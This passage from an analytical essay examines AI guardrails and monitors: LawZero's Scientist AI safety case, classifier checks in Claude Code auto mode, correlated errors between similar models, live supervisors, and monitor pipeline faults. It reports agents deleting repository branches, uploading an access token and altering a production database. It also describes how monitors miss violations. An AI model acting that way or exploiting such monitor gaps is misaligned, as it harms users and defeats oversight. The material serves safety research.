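A neural network that only approximates the posterior does not have this property. Its estimate for the unfamiliar aisle depends on how it generalises, just as the agent's behaviour there depends on how the agent generalises. If both learned from the same recordings, and these never show a forklift reversing in dim light, all three conditions can fail together, and the theorems don't cover any of these failures. The predictor may have no theory that includes such a forklift, the records may not count near misses as harm, and the network's estimate may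 be far from the ideal posterior.

### LawZero's safety case

Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, founded the non-profit LawZero in June 2025 to build such a predictor, called Scientist AI. The Canadian and German governments are backing LawZero with 300 million Canadian dollars, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*.

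A powerful predictor raises a worry that doesn't arise with the bandit. If it had goals of its own, it could deliberately underestimate the harm of actions that serve them. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, argue that a suitable training process is very unlikely to produce such a predictor. The design has two main parts:

- Developers label the training data so that "someone claimed X" is distinct from "X is true". The predictor then has to explain what people write, including their goals and lies, instead of imitating it.
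- Training never rewards a predictor for the consequences of its answers. It uses a fixed dataset, and developers may not choose between versions by what happened after they were deployed. The paper calls this consequence invariance.

A separate program decides whether to release an answer or carry out an action. It compares the predictor's estimates of the probability of harm with and without that answer or action, and blocks it if the log-odds of harm rise by more than a threshold. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)). An increase in risk from 1% to 3% raises the log-odds by 1.12, whereas an increase from 40% to 42% raises them by only 0.08, so a threshold of 0.5 would block the first and permit the second. Because the estimate approximates the posterior average, this rule resembles the average guardrail in the bandit and lacks the guarantee of the plausible set.

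The central theorem concerns "dangerous" predictors. These are predictors that, even behind the guardrail, raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a set limit compared with never answering. The theorem sorts all possible predictors into bands with similar training loss, a measure of how far their answers are from the ideal posterior. Then

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R.

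R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the network's weights are random. C is the largest factor by which training can increase the share in any band. In every band, the share after training is therefore at most C × R, and so is the average over all bands, which is the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor. If R were one in a trillion and C were 1,000, that probability would be at most one in a billion.

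Nobody can compute R or C directly, as the paper acknowledges, so the safety case depends on arguments that both are small. C should be small because training contains no signal that favours dangerous predictors, and R should be small because serious harm requires many wrong answers that fit together.

The paper illustrates this with a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that gradually harms 100 users, each through 100 critical messages. To let all this harm through, the guardrail would have to misjudge all 10,000 messages. If 1% of predictors misjudge any one message, and the errors are independent, the share that misjudges all of them is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The paper stresses that this is only an illustration and that the theorem doesn't assume independence.

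The Knight–Leveson experiment is a good reason not to rely on that illustration. Neural networks tend to treat similar inputs alike, so a single misconception about manipulative messages could produce all 10,000 errors. If one predictor in 100 had this misconception, the share would be 1%. The theorem would still be correct, but R would not be small. The safety case relies on the claim that, within a band, few patterns of error support one particular harmful plan. That claim is plausible for a plan with many different steps, but less so for harm that repeats one mistake.

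Bengio and colleagues propose testing the claim that R is small by training many predictors and searching for dangerous ones within narrow bands of loss. Finding many would refute the claim, but finding none would not prove it.

### What the safety case leaves out

The theorem measures danger relative to the ideal posterior, not the real world. If the dataset contains too little evidence of a hazard, even a perfect predictor will underestimate it, yet that predictor won't count as dangerous under the theorem. The paper states that its theorems do not settle whether the posterior accounts for the relevant hazards. So the theorem doesn't limit misses caused by a gap in the data, which is one of the most likely sources of a shared blind spot.

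A separate assumption is that many individually acceptable releases don't add up to a large risk. If each of 50 releases raised the log-odds of harm by 0.1, and these increases were additive, a 0.1% risk would grow to about 13%.

The safety case also excludes honest mistakes due to a lack of data or computing power, deliberate misuse, adversarial queries, and the safety of agents that use the predictor. In *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), LawZero describes the result as a formal case resting on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. In the same announcement, LawZero's research director, Iulian Serban, calls Scientist AI "the ideal solution" for monitoring frontier AI systems and blocking their harmful actions. But an agent trained against the guardrail could produce adversarial queries, which the theorem doesn't cover.

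### Can a predictor lack goals?

Critics of the earlier Scientist AI proposal doubted that a sharp line separates predictors from agents. For example, a program that rates chess moves only makes predictions, but it becomes a chess player if somebody always plays its highest-rated move. Defenders reply that training selects an agent's outputs for the results they bring about, whereas it selects an honest predictor's answers for their accuracy, whatever people then do with them.

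That reply seems right about hidden goals, but it doesn't make every use of the predictor safe. In an April 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, Bengio explained that people can turn the predictor into an agent just by asking it which actions are likely to achieve a goal, and that LawZero plans to develop such an agent after the guardrail. To serve as a veto, the predictor only has to estimate the harm of actions that another system proposes.

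Another objection is that predictions can change the outcomes they describe. A forecast that a bank will fail, for example, can cause customers to withdraw their money. If training rewarded accuracy on such outcomes, the predictor could improve its score by giving answers that make the future easier to predict. *Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI*, an essay written before the safety case, questions whether an AI that can't model itself could still predict the world, and expects a successful Scientist AI to run into the same alignment failures as an agent.

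The safety case addresses both points. The predictor models the effects of its own answers as the results of an intervention, and those results are never used in the same training run. If several forecasts would each come true once announced, the separate program chooses between them by explicit criteria that people can audit. Later observations may enter the dataset for a future predictor, so the protection depends on developers following the rules each time they train a new version.

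A hidden goal might still arise by accident. The safety case argues that a predictor with such a goal would have to either reveal its reasoning in its explanations or make the coordinated errors that the theorem treats as rare. Bengio has claimed in a talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, that such a system may withhold knowledge but won't lie. The safety case is more cautious, conceding that a network could hold beliefs it can't express in words, so its developers can't fully check whether its answers reflect what it has learned.

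It is also uncertain whether anyone can build the predictor in time. The safety case lists requirements for labelling the data but does not supply a finished method. Wiblin reports criticism that the approach may not be technically solid in practice and may arrive too late to matter. Bengio replied that the stakes justify trying it even without a guarantee of success. According to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*, he has also said that the guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors, which would require computing resources on the scale of the leading companies.

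Starting from an existing language model would be cheaper, and TRT World reports that LawZero planned to use open-source models to demonstrate its method. The safety case, however, specifies a predictor that doesn't start from such a model. It treats experiments with predictors that do as possible supporting evidence. A predictor built on the same language model as the agent could inherit the agent's misconceptions before its own training began.

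## Language models that check other language models' actions

Language models already check the actions of agents that run on language models, and sometimes the checker and the agent use the same model. Such an agent acts by writing tool calls, which are short structured texts that name a function and supply its arguments, for example a refund function with an order number and an amount. Ordinary software, called the agent framework, executes each call, so engineers can add a veto before the call runs.

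### From a proposed call to a verdict

In *Guardian Agent Bench*, Naik, Xu and colleagues (2026) added a checker to the agent framework LlamaIndex. Before a tool runs, the framework sends the checker the proposed call, the conversation so far and a list of the available tools. The checker tests whether the arguments are complete and plausible, whether the agent has skipped a tool that the task requires, and whether the call is redundant or irrelevant. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, performs all three tests, although Naik and colleagues describe them as rule-based.

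The checker can pass the call, send it back with an explanation (for example, that the customer number is missing), or block it. If the call still fails after two retries, the framework blocks it and alerts a person, giving them the full history. When the checker sends a call back, the agent supplies the replacement action. This needs no separate fallback, but it relies on the component that just made the mistake.

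The test used 580 office tasks with simulated tool responses. Without the checker, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 failed 151 of them. With the checker, the agent completed 30 of those 151 and failed 2 of the 429 it had completed before. False alarms were therefore rare, but four in five of the original failures remained.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 also generated the tasks and graded the results. People reviewed every task, and the grader agreed with human annotators on 56 of 60 sampled cases. Still, if the model misunderstands what a task requires, it can make the same mistake when checking and when grading, and the test would then count the error as a success.

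### A deployed checker with published error rates

Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, can edit files and run commands on their computers. By default, it used to ask the user to approve every file change and command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes an alternative in which a classifier reviews each tool call before it runs. This mode is now the default on several Claude subscription plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

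Anthropic keeps a log of incidents in which its agents took more initiative than the user intended. One agent deleted remote branches of a code repository after misreading an instruction. Others uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster and tried to change the structure of a production database. The classifier is meant to stop such "overeager" actions.

It works in two stages, which BestHub's *What Problem Does Claude Code’s Auto Mode Actually Solve?* outlines. The first is a fast filter, deliberately set to block too much. If it flags a call, a slower second stage reasons about the case and can still let the call through. Anthropic measured the error rates of both, and the blog gu-log (2026) reproduces them:

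| Test set | Type of error | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls | False alarms | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

On the real tool calls, the second stage cut false alarms from about 850 to 40, but it also allowed about one in nine of the overeager actions that the first stage had caught. It can't reduce misses because it can't block a call that the first stage passed.

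The 17% is close to a conditional miss rate, because real agents had proposed those 52 actions. But with so few examples, the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. The set also excludes any overeager actions that nobody recognised as overeager.

Even so, the classifier may be much better than the human approval it replaces. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that it caught more dangerous actions than developers who clicked through the approval prompts. The website Hyrax gives figures from August 2026, in which the classifier blocked 937 of 1,053 dangerous commands (89%) and human testers blocked 143 (14%). The testers blocked about 17% of the commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

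An independent stress test produced a much higher miss rate. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes 128 scenarios based on four maintenance tasks, such as deleting old branches or cancelling jobs. The prompts varied in how precisely they specified the target and how much damage a mistake could do. In each scenario, targets the agent was allowed to touch lay next to similar ones it wasn't. Claude Opus, with human verification, judged 142 of the agent's 253 actions unauthorised. Auto mode missed 115 of these (81%) and blocked 22 of the 111 authorised actions.

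As BestHub points out, the result doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because the scenarios were designed to test the boundary between permitted and forbidden targets. But their difficulty may explain only part of the result. The published rates imply that all 49 blocks were among the 160 actions that reached the system's third tier of checks, and that 51 of the 115 misses were among the 93 actions that didn't. If the third tier is the classifier, as the figures suggest, it never judged more than 40% of the missed actions, and a better classifier would not have stopped them.

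The agent in this test ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. According to Claude Almanac, an unofficial guide, the classifier always runs on Sonnet 4.6, whichever model the agent uses, so the two may have shared all their training. We can't tell from the reported figures whether shared training contributed to the misses, because that would require a comparison with a checker built on a different model.

### Agreement beyond what accuracy predicts

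Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar the mistakes of different language models are. Simply counting how often two models agree would be misleading, because accurate models agree whenever both are right. Two unrelated models that are each 90% accurate are both right on 81% of questions. The researchers' measure, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement or CAPA, corrects for this:

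κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

The observed agreement, c_obs, is the probability that the two models would give the same answer if each drew its answer from its own probabilities, averaged over all questions. The expected agreement, c_exp, is what two models with the same accuracy would reach if their mistakes were unrelated. For questions with m options, it is

c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) / (m − 1),

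where p₁ and p₂ are the average probabilities that the models assign to the correct option. The first term covers cases where both are right, and the second covers cases where both happen to pick the same wrong option. A κ of 0 means that the models agree no more than unrelated ones would, and the maximum is 1.

Suppose two models each answer 80 of 100 four-option questions correctly and are always fully certain of their answers. Both are right on 70 questions and both are wrong on 10, and they choose the same wrong option on 8 of those 10. The observed agreement is then 0.78, the expected agreement is 0.64 + 0.04/3, or about 0.653, and κ is about 0.37. The second model gets 20% of all questions wrong, but it gets 50% wrong among the questions that the first model gets wrong.

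If the models had chosen different wrong options on all 10 questions, κ would have been only 0.13. Error consistency, an older measure, is the same whether the models' wrong answers match or differ. The distinction matters for a veto because two different wrong answers can still trigger a fallback, as one of Knight and Leveson's critics pointed out.

Goel and colleagues then tested whether models judge similar models more leniently. They had 39 models answer 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro, a collection of hard problems from 14 fields, once as multiple choice and once in free text. They used the multiple-choice answers to measure accuracy and similarity. Nine judge models marked the free-text answers right or wrong without an answer key.

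All nine judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and marks. This is partly because good judges resemble good models, but the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge, after controlling for accuracy.

In one example, Qwen2.5-72B judged free-text answers from two models. It marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Qwen2.5-7B had scored lower on multiple choice (41%, against 51% for the Llama model). If each model was about as accurate in free text as on multiple choice, Qwen2.5-72B accepted at least half of Qwen2.5-7B's wrong answers and at least a third of Llama-3.1-70B's.

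Goel and colleagues also found that popular models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. Using a checker from a different company than the agent may therefore add less diversity than it seems to.

These results are about exam questions and apply only partly to vetoes. Some shared errors would carry over. If two models both believe that a command only previews a deletion, one will propose it and the other will approve it. But the incidents in Anthropic's log came from misjudging what the user wanted, which a benchmark like MMLU-Pro hardly tests. A checker also has advantages over the judges in this experiment, because it often doesn't need to solve the task itself and can block an action when in doubt. The study gives good reason to suspect that similar models miss the same harmful actions, but it doesn't measure how often. The judges were also 2024 models, and newer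 ones may behave differently.

### Supervising an agent while it works

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, tested newer models on actions instead of exam questions. Their agents work in the simulated back office of an online shop, where they compensate customers for late deliveries and handle product recalls. Before every irreversible action, such as a refund or an e-mail, a supervising model receives the history of the run and the pending action. It can replace one action per run with another, but has no access to the run's outcome.

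The main test used 62 runs that were heading for failure and 25 that were heading for success. Because an agent may recover by luck when it gets a second chance, the researchers restored the exact state before each intervention and let the agent continue five times after the supervisor's action and five times after its own original action. The effect of an intervention is the difference between the two success rates, in percentage points. The net score averages this effect over all 87 runs and deducts 5 points for each intervention.

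| Supervisor | Intervened in failing runs | Effect on failing runs | False alarms | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59 of 62 | +45.5 | 2 of 25 | +29.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 62 of 62 | +43.5 | 3 of 25 | +27.5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61 of 62 | +35.5 | 1 of 25 | +21.7 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 62 of 62 | +32.9 | 8 of 25 | +19.7 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62 of 62 | +30.6 | 3 of 25 | +18.1 |

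The supervisors intervened in almost every failing run, so by that measure they missed at most 5%. But roughly half of these runs still failed even with the best supervisor. The identity in the first section assumes that a caught proposal does no damage, and here the replacement action often didn't fix the problem. Some runs contained several mistakes, which a single action can't always repair.

GPT-6.1 Sol raised the success rate by 45.2 points when it corrected complete failed runs afterwards, one of the better results among 13 models, but by only 30.6 points when it supervised the same runs live. In 81% of its live interventions on those runs, it made the agent read a document or an order instead of correcting the pending action. It also tended to intervene early, which left the agent time to repeat the mistake.

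False alarms did no harm in this environment, since the agents usually completed the task anyway. An unnecessary intervention could do much more harm elsewhere. The ranking of the supervisors is also uncertain, because only 3 of the 10 differences between them were statistically significant and the top two were too close to separate.

Three of the supervisors also served as agents, but Canale and Soulis don't break down the results by pairing. Their totals allow a rough estimate of how much DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which had produced 41 of the 62 failing runs, helped on its own failures. If it had perfectly repaired the other 21 runs and none of its own, its average effect would have been 34 points. Its actual average effect was 43.5 points, so it must have raised the success rate on its own failures by at least 14 points on average.

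A model can therefore catch and repair some of its own mistakes. One likely reason is that it used no extended reasoning as an agent but produced about 8,700 tokens per decision as a supervisor. The calculation can't show whether a different model would have repaired more.

The 13 models that corrected failed runs afterwards often chose the same step to correct. On a typical run, 62% of model pairs agreed, although the runs averaged 66 steps. This agreement was often justified, because corrections at the most popular step worked better than corrections elsewhere. But all 13 models failed to repair the same 5 of the 62 runs. The models may share a blind spot on those runs, or perhaps no single action could have saved them.

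### When the evidence doesn't reach the checker

Even an accurate checker can't prevent a violation if the framework doesn't give the checker the information it needs or ignores its verdict. *Monitor-Validity Failures* (Liao, 2026) documents 18 cases from 11 software projects in which the monitor was installed and the application worked normally, but evidence of a violation didn't get through. In NeMo Guardrails, for example, a detector correctly reported that an output matched a forbidden pattern, but the framework released the output because it never connected the report to the decision to block.

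Liao sorts the cases by where the connection broke:

- In five cases, the evidence was attached to a different object from the one the monitor read. One policy analyser recognised a forbidden call nested inside a message, but the label "pending" was attached only to the message as a whole. The analyser therefore discarded the violation as not pending.
- In five cases, including NeMo Guardrails, a detector's result never led to the intended action.
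- In four cases, two fields described the same event and the monitor relied on the wrong one, such as a harmless text beside a structured tool call.
- In four cases, the framework had gained a new kind of input, such as images or live streams, that the monitor didn't inspect.

Fourteen of the 18 faults affected a point where the system should have blocked, interrupted or otherwise controlled an action. Liao compared each faulty version with its repair, and doesn't claim that the monitor had worked in an earlier version. Eight cases were gaps in coverage of newly supported inputs. The collection can't show how common such faults are, because Liao selected cases that could be reproduced reliably. A later search through 300 recent proposed code changes confirmed one more.

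The conditional miss rate on an affected path is 100%, whichever model does the checking. A second checker that reads the same incomplete record would miss the same violations, even if it came from another company and had different training. Ordinary software tests may not reveal the fault either, because the application does everything its users expect.

Liao's remedy is to plant a harmless marker that the monitor should catch, only in the part of the system that has changed. The test checks whether the monitor receives the marker and whether the block follows. Both checks are necessary because the detector in NeMo Guardrails would have passed the first but failed the second.

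### Fixed rules

The most direct way to give a checker different weaknesses from the agent is to build it without a language model. For example, ordinary code can refuse any refund that exceeds the price of the order. It shares no training data with the agent, and it always gives the same verdict on the same call.

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) cites two systems that enforce rules on agents' actions. AgentSpec, a simple language for writing such rules, prevented unsafe executions in more than 90% of cases with code-running agents. Agent-C enforces rules about the order of actions, and agents using it followed these rules perfectly on retail and airline tasks.

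This is strong evidence for harms that somebody has written down as rules, but many overeager actions are hard to capture in a rule. Whether an agent may delete a branch depends on what the user meant, so a fixed rule must either forbid all such deletions or allow some wrong ones. Bensalem and colleagues also acknowledge that translating a company's policies into precise rules is still an unsolved problem.

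### A predictor trained on outcomes

A language-model checker can also learn from the outcomes of actions instead of from texts that people have labelled as safe or unsafe. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, this way. Their checker, ReGuard, is a safety filter that learns a safety value and a fallback together, as the block-plucking robot's filter does, but it works from text descriptions instead of camera images.

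In the main test, a language model steered a simulated car past obstacles. ReGuard was trained on the car's distance from the nearest obstacle or road edge, including at later steps. Pandya and colleagues compared ReGuard with larger general-purpose models that had no training for the task. The first two columns of figures show how well each system's fallback drove by itself, and the last two show how well the system judged proposed actions. An action counts as safe if the system's own fallback could still prevent a failure afterwards.

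| System | Reached the goal | Crashed or left the road | Safe actions accepted | Unsafe actions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% | 99% | 56% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% | 2% | 92% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 22.3% | 72.5% | 52% | 58% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 22.8% | 76.8% | 95% | 5% |

GPT-5 rejected most unsafe actions only because it rejected nearly everything. Training on outcomes made ReGuard a much more useful checker. It drove far better and raised hardly any false alarms, but it missed 44% of the unsafe actions because it overestimated how well its own fallback would work.

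A monitor must also be trained to look far enough ahead. Pandya and colleagues trained another monitor to predict only whether the next step would cause a crash. Even with a capable fallback, it hardly increased the number of safe arrivals, because it usually intervened too late.

In a shopping test where the agent had to bring a customer's cart under a $50 budget, ReGuard succeeded from seven of eight starting points. GPT-4o did as well without special training, so general knowledge may be enough for everyday tasks like this.

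The method needs a simulator that reliably shows when harm occurs, and Pandya and colleagues note that many tasks don't have one. It also leaves both ReGuard and the agent dependent on a text description of the road.

### Layers with conditional guarantees

Bensalem and colleagues argue that no single checker is enough, because the information needed to judge an action becomes available at different times. They propose three layers and illustrate them with a robot that visits residents in a care home. The first layer compares the robot's plan with its instructions and the rules, and rejects a visit during rest hours. The second checks the current situation and cancels the visit to Room 15 because a clinical procedure is under way. The third controls the robot's movement and stops it when a resident steps into the corridor.

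Let U, O and F stand for the guarantees of these three layers. The probability that all of them hold is

P(safe) = P(U) × P(O | U) × P(F | U and O).

The second factor is the probability that the second guarantee holds when the first does, and the third is the probability that the third guarantee holds when the first two do. The formula therefore remains correct even if the layers tend to fail together. Engineers who know only the three separate probabilities can still calculate a lower limit on the probability that all three guarantees hold by adding the three and subtracting 2. If each probability is 99%, the limit is 97%.

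Each layer guards against a different danger, however, so none can make up for a gap in another. Correlated failures therefore lower the overall failure rate here, whereas they raise it in a pair of redundant programs. If each of the three guarantees fails in 1% of cases, something goes wrong in 3% of cases when the failures never coincide, but in only 1% when they always do.

The formula is elementary probability, so its practical use depends on whether anyone can measure its factors. Bensalem and colleagues give illustrative estimates and list the obstacles to measurement. Each step of an agent's run depends on the previous ones, and the same instruction can produce different plans, so standard statistical limits don't apply directly.

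To make the layers less dependent on one language model, they also suggest basing the third layer on a separate model of the robot's motion and using different language models for the other two. Using different language models helps only partly, because the leading models share much of their training data and all the layers process the same plan. Engineers who replace the underlying language model can keep the structure but have to estimate every probability again.
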